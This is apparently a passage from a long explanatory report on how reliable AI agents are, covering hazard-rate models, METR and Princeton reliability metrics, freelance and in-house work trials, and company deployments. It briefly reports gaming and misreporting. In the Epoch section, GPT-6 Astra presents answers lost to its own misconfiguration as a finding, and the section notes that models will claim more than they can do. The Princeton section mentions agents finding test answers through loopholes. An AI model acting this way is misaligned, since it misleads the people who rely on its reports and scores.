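A falling hazard rate means that agents are more reliable on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but less reliable on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon. The table applies both models to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

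| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard rate | Longest task, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

On either model, an agent that can often do two days' work can't be trusted with more than a few minutes of it if only one failure in a hundred is acceptable. But the two models' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17, and METR's logistic curve gives a third estimate. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times as high, which would be around 17 minutes here. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but says the data aren't enough to choose between them.

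Even METR's formula can give very different 99% horizons, depending on its slope. If the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives about ten minutes. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, it gives less than half a minute.

None of these curves is very trustworthy so far from the middle of the data. For example, the Weibull curve fitted to the human results implies that METR's testers were 99% reliable only on tasks lasting well under a second, which can't be right for skilled professionals.

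Testing the agent in the table on more short tasks would help to show whether its hazard rate is constant. If it is, the agent should fail about once in 1,400 attempts at tasks that take people one minute. On the Weibull model, it should fail about once in 90. Researchers could easily distinguish these rates with a thousand such tasks, provided that nearly all of them had clear instructions and were marked correctly.

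### Do errors really accumulate minute by minute?

METR's results for individual tasks suggest another reason for the falling hazard rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had faced the same risk per minute on all of them, it would have had roughly an even chance on each, and would have succeeded in all six attempts METR usually makes on only about 2% of the tasks. Its failures therefore depended much more on which task it had than on bad luck along the way.

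A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The results were more evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant risk per minute would not produce such similar results on two-minute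 and 30-minute tasks, because an agent that completed 99% of the former would complete only 86% of the latter.

If an agent fails because of bad luck, running it again will often help, but if it fails because it can't do certain tasks, the company using it needs to find out which those are and give them to somebody else. In the second case, an agent might be 99.9% reliable on familiar hour-long tasks and useless on others of the same length, so a single 99% horizon would not describe its reliability on either kind.

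### How long each nine might take

In Hamilton's fits, *k* hardly changed between older and newer AI models. The newer ones had lower hazard rates throughout a task, which lengthens the horizons for every success rate in the same proportion. If that continues, both survival models give the same rough forecast that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, will take a fixed amount of calendar time.

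With a constant hazard rate, each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) shortens the horizon tenfold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents need about a year to make up the loss. In the Weibull model with *k* = 0.6, each extra nine shortens the horizon about 46-fold, and making up the loss takes about 20 months. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon in the first model, and about three years after it in the second. So if agents now succeed half the time on week-long tasks, they would succeed 99% of the time on them in late 2028 under the first model or late 2029 under the second.

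When Ord did a similar calculation in 2025, he assumed a constant hazard rate and a doubling time of seven months, and the delay was about four years. A steady rate of one nine every year or two would match Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work, but only if AI companies can keep improving at their present pace. It would also be much faster than the rate for self-driving cars, which needed roughly five years per nine. But the forecast applies to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic marking, and it relies on curves that nobody has tested at 99%.

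### Should agents have to beat a number or a person?

People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed threshold such as 99% may be the wrong standard. An employer choosing between an agent and a contractor wants to know which is more likely to succeed. METR's testers completed only about half of the 90-minute tasks, far short of 99%, yet companies pay people like them to do this work.

On METR's fitted curves, GPT-5 was more reliable than the human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon. By this measure, agents are much more capable than their 99% horizons suggest, but the measure is extremely unstable. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the model's curve doesn't cross the human one until tasks reach 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If we assume that better-motivated testers would have done twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the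 crossing point drops to 36 minutes.

METR considers its human success rates weak evidence because the testers had limited incentives to keep going. The testers also worked alone on unfamiliar projects, whereas an employee can ask a colleague what an instruction means and often knows from experience which part of a job is likely to go wrong.

Comparing agents with people is still the right approach for work that people now do with a tolerable number of mistakes. A fixed threshold makes more sense where an agent replaces ordinary software, such as a program that issues payments, because the rest of the system relies on that component almost never failing.

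### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The *p*^*n* model assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Later turns were no harder than the first and required no new knowledge.

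Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. Models' difficulty with long texts could have caused part of the drop, so the researchers tested the effect of earlier errors separately by rewriting the record of previous turns. Some versions contained only correct answers, and others contained a chosen share of wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to get the next turn wrong. Language models learn to continue a text in the style in which it began, so a record full of wrong sums apparently makes another wrong sum more likely.

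Larger models could keep going for more turns, but they still showed this effect. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the researchers had put into the record. They could also do far more steps within a single answer. GPT-5 completed over 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

The hazard rate rose during the task in the older models but falls in Hamilton's fits. These results are compatible because Sinha's experiment used equally hard steps, which let it isolate what happens within one task, while METR's data combine many tasks of very different difficulty. Nearly all leading agents now reason before answering, so the experiment is better evidence of how errors can spread than of how often they do today. An agent that writes a false assumption into its notes on the first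 day could still build on it for the rest of the week.

### A million steps without an error

One way to keep an agent from being misled by its past work is to withhold that work from it. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin used this idea to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

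A model that got 99.99% of the moves right would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle by itself. The researchers split the work so that each call to a small, cheap model produced a single move. The call included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. They repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

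Voting of this kind is very powerful when the model is usually right. Suppose it gives the correct move with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The chance that the correct move is the first to lead by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99%, a three-vote lead leaves about one wrong move in 970,000, which would give a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. A four-vote lead leaves about one in 96 million and raises the chance to 99%. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

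This disproves the idea that errors must ruin any sufficiently long task. It doesn't show that agents can do a million steps of ordinary work, because the puzzle has several convenient features that most jobs lack:

- The researchers supplied the strategy. A program of about a dozen lines can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether the model could follow a method, not whether it could find one.
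- The position of the discs contains everything the model needs to choose the next move. A programmer who is hunting for a fault also has to remember what she has already tried and why it didn't work.
- Two answers are either the same move or different moves, so a computer can count votes. Two good paragraphs of a report will almost never be identical.
- The model was usually right at every step. If it preferred the wrong move 60% of the time at some position, waiting for a three-vote lead would select that move 77% of the time.

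METR's typical long task is something like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new problem, so nobody can write down the steps in advance. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

Splitting and voting should still help with the parts of such a job that have definite answers, like copying figures from invoices into a database. Tests can play a similar role in software, as a proof checker did for all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof. But if an agent has misunderstood what its user wants, the votes may be unanimous on every line of a program that solves the wrong problem.

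## Are agents becoming more reliable as they become more capable?

An agent that completes half of its tasks may succeed every time on the same half, or it may have an even chance on every task. Running each task once doesn't distinguish these cases, because either agent would score about 50%. GPT-5 fell somewhere between the two on METR's longer tasks.

Researchers therefore run each task several times and report two measures. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@*k* to a 2021 paper on AI-written code and pass^*k* to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. With five attempts, the steady agent scores 50% on both measures, while the erratic one has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Pass@*k* suits work that a proof checker can verify, since failed attempts do no harm. An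 airline that lets an agent issue refunds unchecked needs one with a high pass^*k*.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimate of pass^*k* is the share of sets of *k* runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Only one of the 45 sets of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would manage that 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The estimate is accurate on average over many tasks but can be far off for a single task.

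### Four dimensions of reliability

The most detailed study of whether agents are becoming more reliable comes from a group at Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics to cover them. These are the dimensions, with one metric for each:

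- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Outcome consistency measures how often it gets the same result.
- Robustness is whether an agent still performs well when conditions change. To measure sensitivity to wording, the researchers reword the instructions and divide the new success rate by the old one, with a maximum score of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.
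- Predictability is whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail. Calibration compares its stated confidence with its results. An agent that is always 90% sure and is right 60% of the time is off by 30 percentage points and scores 0.70.
- Safety, which the researchers define narrowly, is how often an agent breaks the rules and how much harm results. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation, such as charging a customer the wrong amount.

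If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency *p*, its outcome consistency for that task is (2*p* − 1)². A task it always solves scores 1, and so does a task it never solves, because failing every time is also perfectly consistent. A task it solves 80% of the time scores 0.36, and a task it solves 50% of the time scores 0. The overall score is the average across all tasks.

The preprint miscalculated outcome consistency. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that the original formula overstated the variation between runs. Any task with mixed results scored zero, so four successes out of five counted as no better than an even split. *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected scores on the dashboard, for a slightly different set of models,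 range from 55% to 87%. The final version also closed three loopholes that let agents find the test's answers, for example on websites that hosted copies.

### Fifteen models, two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and people get over 90% of them right. The study used a standard subset of 165. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up correct. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

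The researchers planned to run each task five times. They also tried five rewordings of the instructions, changed the format of the data, and injected faults such as timeouts. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rewordings and judged whether agents had broken any rules.

Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little in 24 months, while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, while the open web used in GAIA gives an agent many more ways to go wrong.

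Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways.

Many agents were still sensitive to wording. GPT-4o reworded the instructions to imitate hurried users, with typos, fragments and phrases like "latest census pls". Most leading models handled these rewordings well on τ-bench, but on GAIA their scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly and scored 0.77 for wording, so it got only about 53% of the reworded ones right. Some of that loss may have occurred because GPT-4o left out details that the agent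 needed.

Calibration improved, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Agents' confidence scores became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones on τ-bench, but on GAIA they stayed about the same or got worse. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

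Most agents also scored close to 1 when the researchers injected faults, but this test was milder than it sounds. The software started a fault in 20% of tool calls, then automatically retried those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore have had to handle an error in only about 2% of calls.

### What the overall score hides

The table compares three models on τ-bench. Its figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the equivalent pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, except for the last row, which follows from the rows for accuracy and outcome consistency. Since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p* + 4*p*², the average chance of succeeding twice in a row is

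pass^2 = accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Two successes in a row (pass^2) | 15% | 55% | 75% |

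From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83, but the chance of succeeding twice in a row rose fivefold. Much of Haiku's consistency came from failing the same tasks every time. The comparison exaggerates the pace of progress, since Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new. But the GAIA results also show that agents with similar reliability scores can differ greatly in how often they succeed repeatedly. One agent there answered 26% of questions correctly and had an overall reliability of 0.82, while another answered 79% correctly and scored 0.84. By the formula above, the first would succeed twice in a row on about 21% of questions and the second on about 75%.

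The researchers designed their metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, which is a sensible way to study consistency by itself. But most people who ask whether agents are becoming more reliable want to know whether they can count on an agent to do the job, and pass^*k* is a better guide to that. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability this way, as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every run.

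Higher accuracy also seems to have improved calibration more than the researchers intended. They found that agents on τ-bench were generally overconfident. If overconfidence accounts for the whole calibration error, average stated confidence was about 88% for both Haiku and GPT-5.2 and about 90% for GPT-5.5. Confidence would then have stayed nearly constant while accuracy rose closer to it. GPT-5.5's confidence did distinguish better between its successes and failures. When one of its successes was compared with one of its failures, its confidence had been higher for the success 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for Haiku, which was worse than guessing.

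Weighting consistency, predictability and robustness equally also makes progress look slower. Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, so a third of its overall score had almost no room to rise. The researchers left safety out because averaging it in could hide a rare catastrophe. That is a good reason, but the overall score therefore misses one of the largest improvements, the fall in rule violations from 64% of tasks to 6%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends using the same metrics separately and setting minimum results before the runs begin. This seems wiser for a bank, because high consistency elsewhere can't make up for unauthorized payments.

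Other weaknesses could bias the results in either direction:

- With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, one task can change average outcome consistency by up to 0.04. The whole difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is smaller than that.
- The researchers used a single setup for each test, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, from the same group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on another test, CORE-Bench, when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the group's own setup.
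- The researchers set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, most of them newer, don't allow this and ran on their default settings. This may have made older models look steadier by comparison.
- In late November 2026 the dashboard still had no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May.

### Repeated runs with newer models

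At least one later study found reliability rising much faster than accuracy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, released less than nine months later, the average success rate rose from 46% to 58%, while the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row rose from 12% to 47%. Roughly, GPT-6 Astra could do almost half the tasks nearly every time and succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts at the rest. Because its failures were mostly concentrated in particular tasks, an employer could learn which tasks to give it.

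This wasn't true of all recent models. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reached 22%. Much of OpenAI's improvement on this test therefore came with a single model, GPT-6 Astra, and may not continue at that rate.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), a test on programming tasks in unfamiliar software, shows that the more accurate of two agents can be the less consistent one. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so on only nine. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that can test several attempts and keep the best should therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while one that must rely on a single attempt may be better off with GPT-6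 Astra.

Average scores can completely hide this kind of variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks it already had recorded results for. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time. Results varied from run to run on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. Yet each model's average score hardly changed, because gains and losses canceled out.

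Consistency may have stayed flat for two years and then improved quickly because an agent learning a task usually goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding before it always succeeds, so its outcome consistency falls before it rises. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models in 23,392 attempts, found that the four models that did best on very long tasks had more than twice as much variation in their results there as on short tasks. Most of the weaker models had no such increase because they simply failed. Many models in the Princeton study may have been partway through this learning process on GAIA, and GPT-6 Astra may have completed it on many business tasks. This would fit both sets of results, though nobody seems to have tested it by tracking the same tasks across successive models.

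### Could capability make reliability measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues respond in an appendix to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tests, and that researchers will keep making the tests harder. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy can pose very different problems. If one always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find the cause or avoid giving it those tasks, which they can't do if the other fails on different tasks each time.

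If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency could be anything from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it is very informative. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, which leaves little to learn from measuring it. The objection is therefore right about consistency once an agent reaches 99% accuracy on the tasks it will actually meet.

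The link with accuracy is much weaker for the other dimensions of reliability. An agent that is 99% accurate with clearly written instructions may do considerably worse when the instructions contain typos. Its remaining failures could be misnamed folders or deleted databases, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

In their essay, the researchers suggest that reliability would stop being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work at three to five nines of accuracy, but they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, which is essentially Karpathy's march of nines. For that reason, they reject a straight-line extension of their own trend, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years.

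Counting in nines also makes the gap between capability and reliability look smaller. On τ-bench, the failure rate fell from 79.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 20.5% for GPT-5.5, a gain of about 0.6 of a nine. The overall reliability score went from 0.30 short of a perfect 1 to 0.11 short, a gain of about 0.4 of a nine. The comparison is rough because the reliability score isn't a failure rate. On this scale, reliability improved about two thirds as fast as accuracy, and neither gained a whole nine in two years.

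## What happens when agents are given real work?

In paid work, the person who needs the result decides whether it is good enough to use. Most tests of agents are easier to pass, because a program grades them and can check only the parts of a job with definite answers. Since late 2025, researchers have also judged agents as an employer or client would, and OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on the agents their own staff use.

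### Eleven tasks from a research institute

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

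Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch counts this as failure because it would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Nothing had crashed, so the agent received no error message.

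An agent can score 65% on a task's requirements and still complete very few tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% it would meet all ten about 1% of the time, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. An agent could therefore improve for a long time without finishing many more tasks, then quite suddenly start finishing most of them. Real requirements aren't equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect the models were mostly meeting the easier ones.

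One task did cross the threshold, which was making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one at the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. The success rate may be below 90%, but whoever asked for the chart will look at it anyway. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered also makes later scores understate their progress.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work to agents. They failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch repeated the larger study in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Eleven tasks are too few to measure reliability precisely, but they show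 what kinds of mistake an employer would have to correct.

Agents did badly when Epoch gave them an entire research project. The task was to invent an AI training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

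### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI run a much larger test, the Remote Labor Index. It has 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

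When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the roughly 21% that Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives for each of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's total had thus risen from six of the 240 projects to about 99 in just over a year.

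The agents improved partly because the models were better and partly because the test setup changed. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let agents operate desktop software and work for up to 24 hours, and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. A paying customer could do the same, so the improvement is still real.

The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, which is a small improvement when measured in nines, about a fifth of one. This helps clients a lot if they can quickly tell good work from bad, but very little if they want to use the results without checking them.

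Flawed work can be hard to spot. One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A client would have had to open the model to discover that.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of checking, and set its threshold to match the overall success rate that human evaluators gave earlier models. The judge passed far too many of the newer models' projects, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A company could therefore use such a judge to choose a model, but shouldn't use it to approve the work.

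The July tests allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every project had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average project value of around $580. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $360 on the same budget. The actual costs are lower because many projects finished under budget, but the client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

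In the July tests, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. An agent may finish hours of coding in minutes but fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional can transcribe quickly. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate time horizons from the index. If the pattern still holds for Fable 5.2, the model would succeed on fewer than half of the projects at any length, so it has no 50% time horizon on freelance work. The models of accumulating error that fit METR's software tasks fairly well are therefore a poor guide to work this varied.

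### Inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how its own researchers use agents. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents now did three days' work for every day its human researchers did. But the newsletter The Rundown AI notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

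OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a post about where agents speed up research and where they still struggle. By then, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

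Google's assessment is more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and notes that people remain involved although agents are automating some parts.

Naam uses data from the two companies to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. When he uses the best models of September 2026 instead, the ratios rise to 133 and 177. These larger ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, but the smaller ratios are fairer because they compare the same models.

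The gap is also large at 50% success. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours should have a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's November estimate for the best models was about a working week, or 20 times as long. But the two sets of figures differ in several ways unrelated to the agents' ability.

One difference is how METR and OpenAI treat human help. METR's agents work alone until they succeed or fail. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in because it is quicker than waiting or because the plan has changed, and the task then no longer counts as finished without help. Some of those agents would have succeeded if left alone.

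METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and its first study of time horizons found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI bases its task lengths on how fast its own researchers work, a job that it counts as one hour might count as five or more on METR's scale. That difference alone could explain much of the 33-fold ratio.

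As critics have pointed out, some tasks at work are also impossible as assigned, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, whatever its length. To complete 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 89% of the possible ones. If success declines with task length as gently as OpenAI's figures suggest, the measured 80% horizon would be about a third of the horizon on possible tasks alone. If more than one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

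The Rundown AI notes another difference: OpenAI's September charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Omitting them could bias the success rate in either direction.

Naam is right that a model's one-week horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean a company can hand it a week-long job. But his ratios don't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33, because the two horizons measure different things.

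Naam's evidence on growth is harder to dismiss. He finds OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, and a fixed difference in definitions would affect both ends of that period equally. But OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend. Anthropic has published less than OpenAI, and he criticizes the company for making METR redact the strongest evidence from a recent assessment of how much its models speed up research.

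### How companies limit their agents

Companies that use agents usually limit how far an error can spread. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 detailed case studies. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge. Limiting the number of steps makes sense because small errors add up quickly over a longer task.

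Companies were still taking this approach in November 2026, according to *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026), a review of recent deployments. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, but engineers check the output and decide how to act on it. Credit memos at DBS Bank pass through a chain of 70 to 80 specialized agents, and employees are responsible for the final analysis. If each of 75 agents had a 99% chance of doing its part correctly and nobody checked their work, fewer than half the memos would be free of errors.

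A company can limit what an agent may do without dictating how it works. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, sends fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't script every step its agents take on other cases, because agents following a strict script couldn't handle situations the developers hadn't foreseen. Most of Lorica's examples come from companies describing their own projects or from the firms that sell them the software, so they probably overrepresent successes.

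Many of the delays he describes have little to do with reliability. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining its customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to answer fans' questions. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI prototypes had never reached wide use and responded by building a shared platform for running agents.

One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine giving the job to a skilled new employee with the same files and permissions. If the employee would fail too, a more reliable agent wouldn't help. No employee could have answered a Tottenham fan's question from records that nobody had combined. But Epoch gave its models about what a new employee gets, so most of the failures there came from the models themselves.

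OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also suggests that preparation matters. It reports that the most advanced corporate users have the same models as everyone else but give agents more of the context and tools they need for complex work. OpenAI sells those models, so it has an interest in blaming poor results on customers' preparation, but the claim fits Lorica's cases.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

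In August 2025 many news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at MIT. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

They found that 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 5% is a share of all the organizations, so about one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organizations piloting one and 40% putting one into use.

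None of these figures measures how often an AI system did its task correctly. A tool could work perfectly and still count as a failure because staff ignored it or because nobody measured what it saved. The researchers mainly blamed tools that failed to learn from feedback or fit into existing work. That diagnosis is plausible, but NANDA develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, so it had an interest in finding existing tools inadequate. The study covers the first half of 2025, before most companies had tried agents capable of long tasks.

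### When agents did damage

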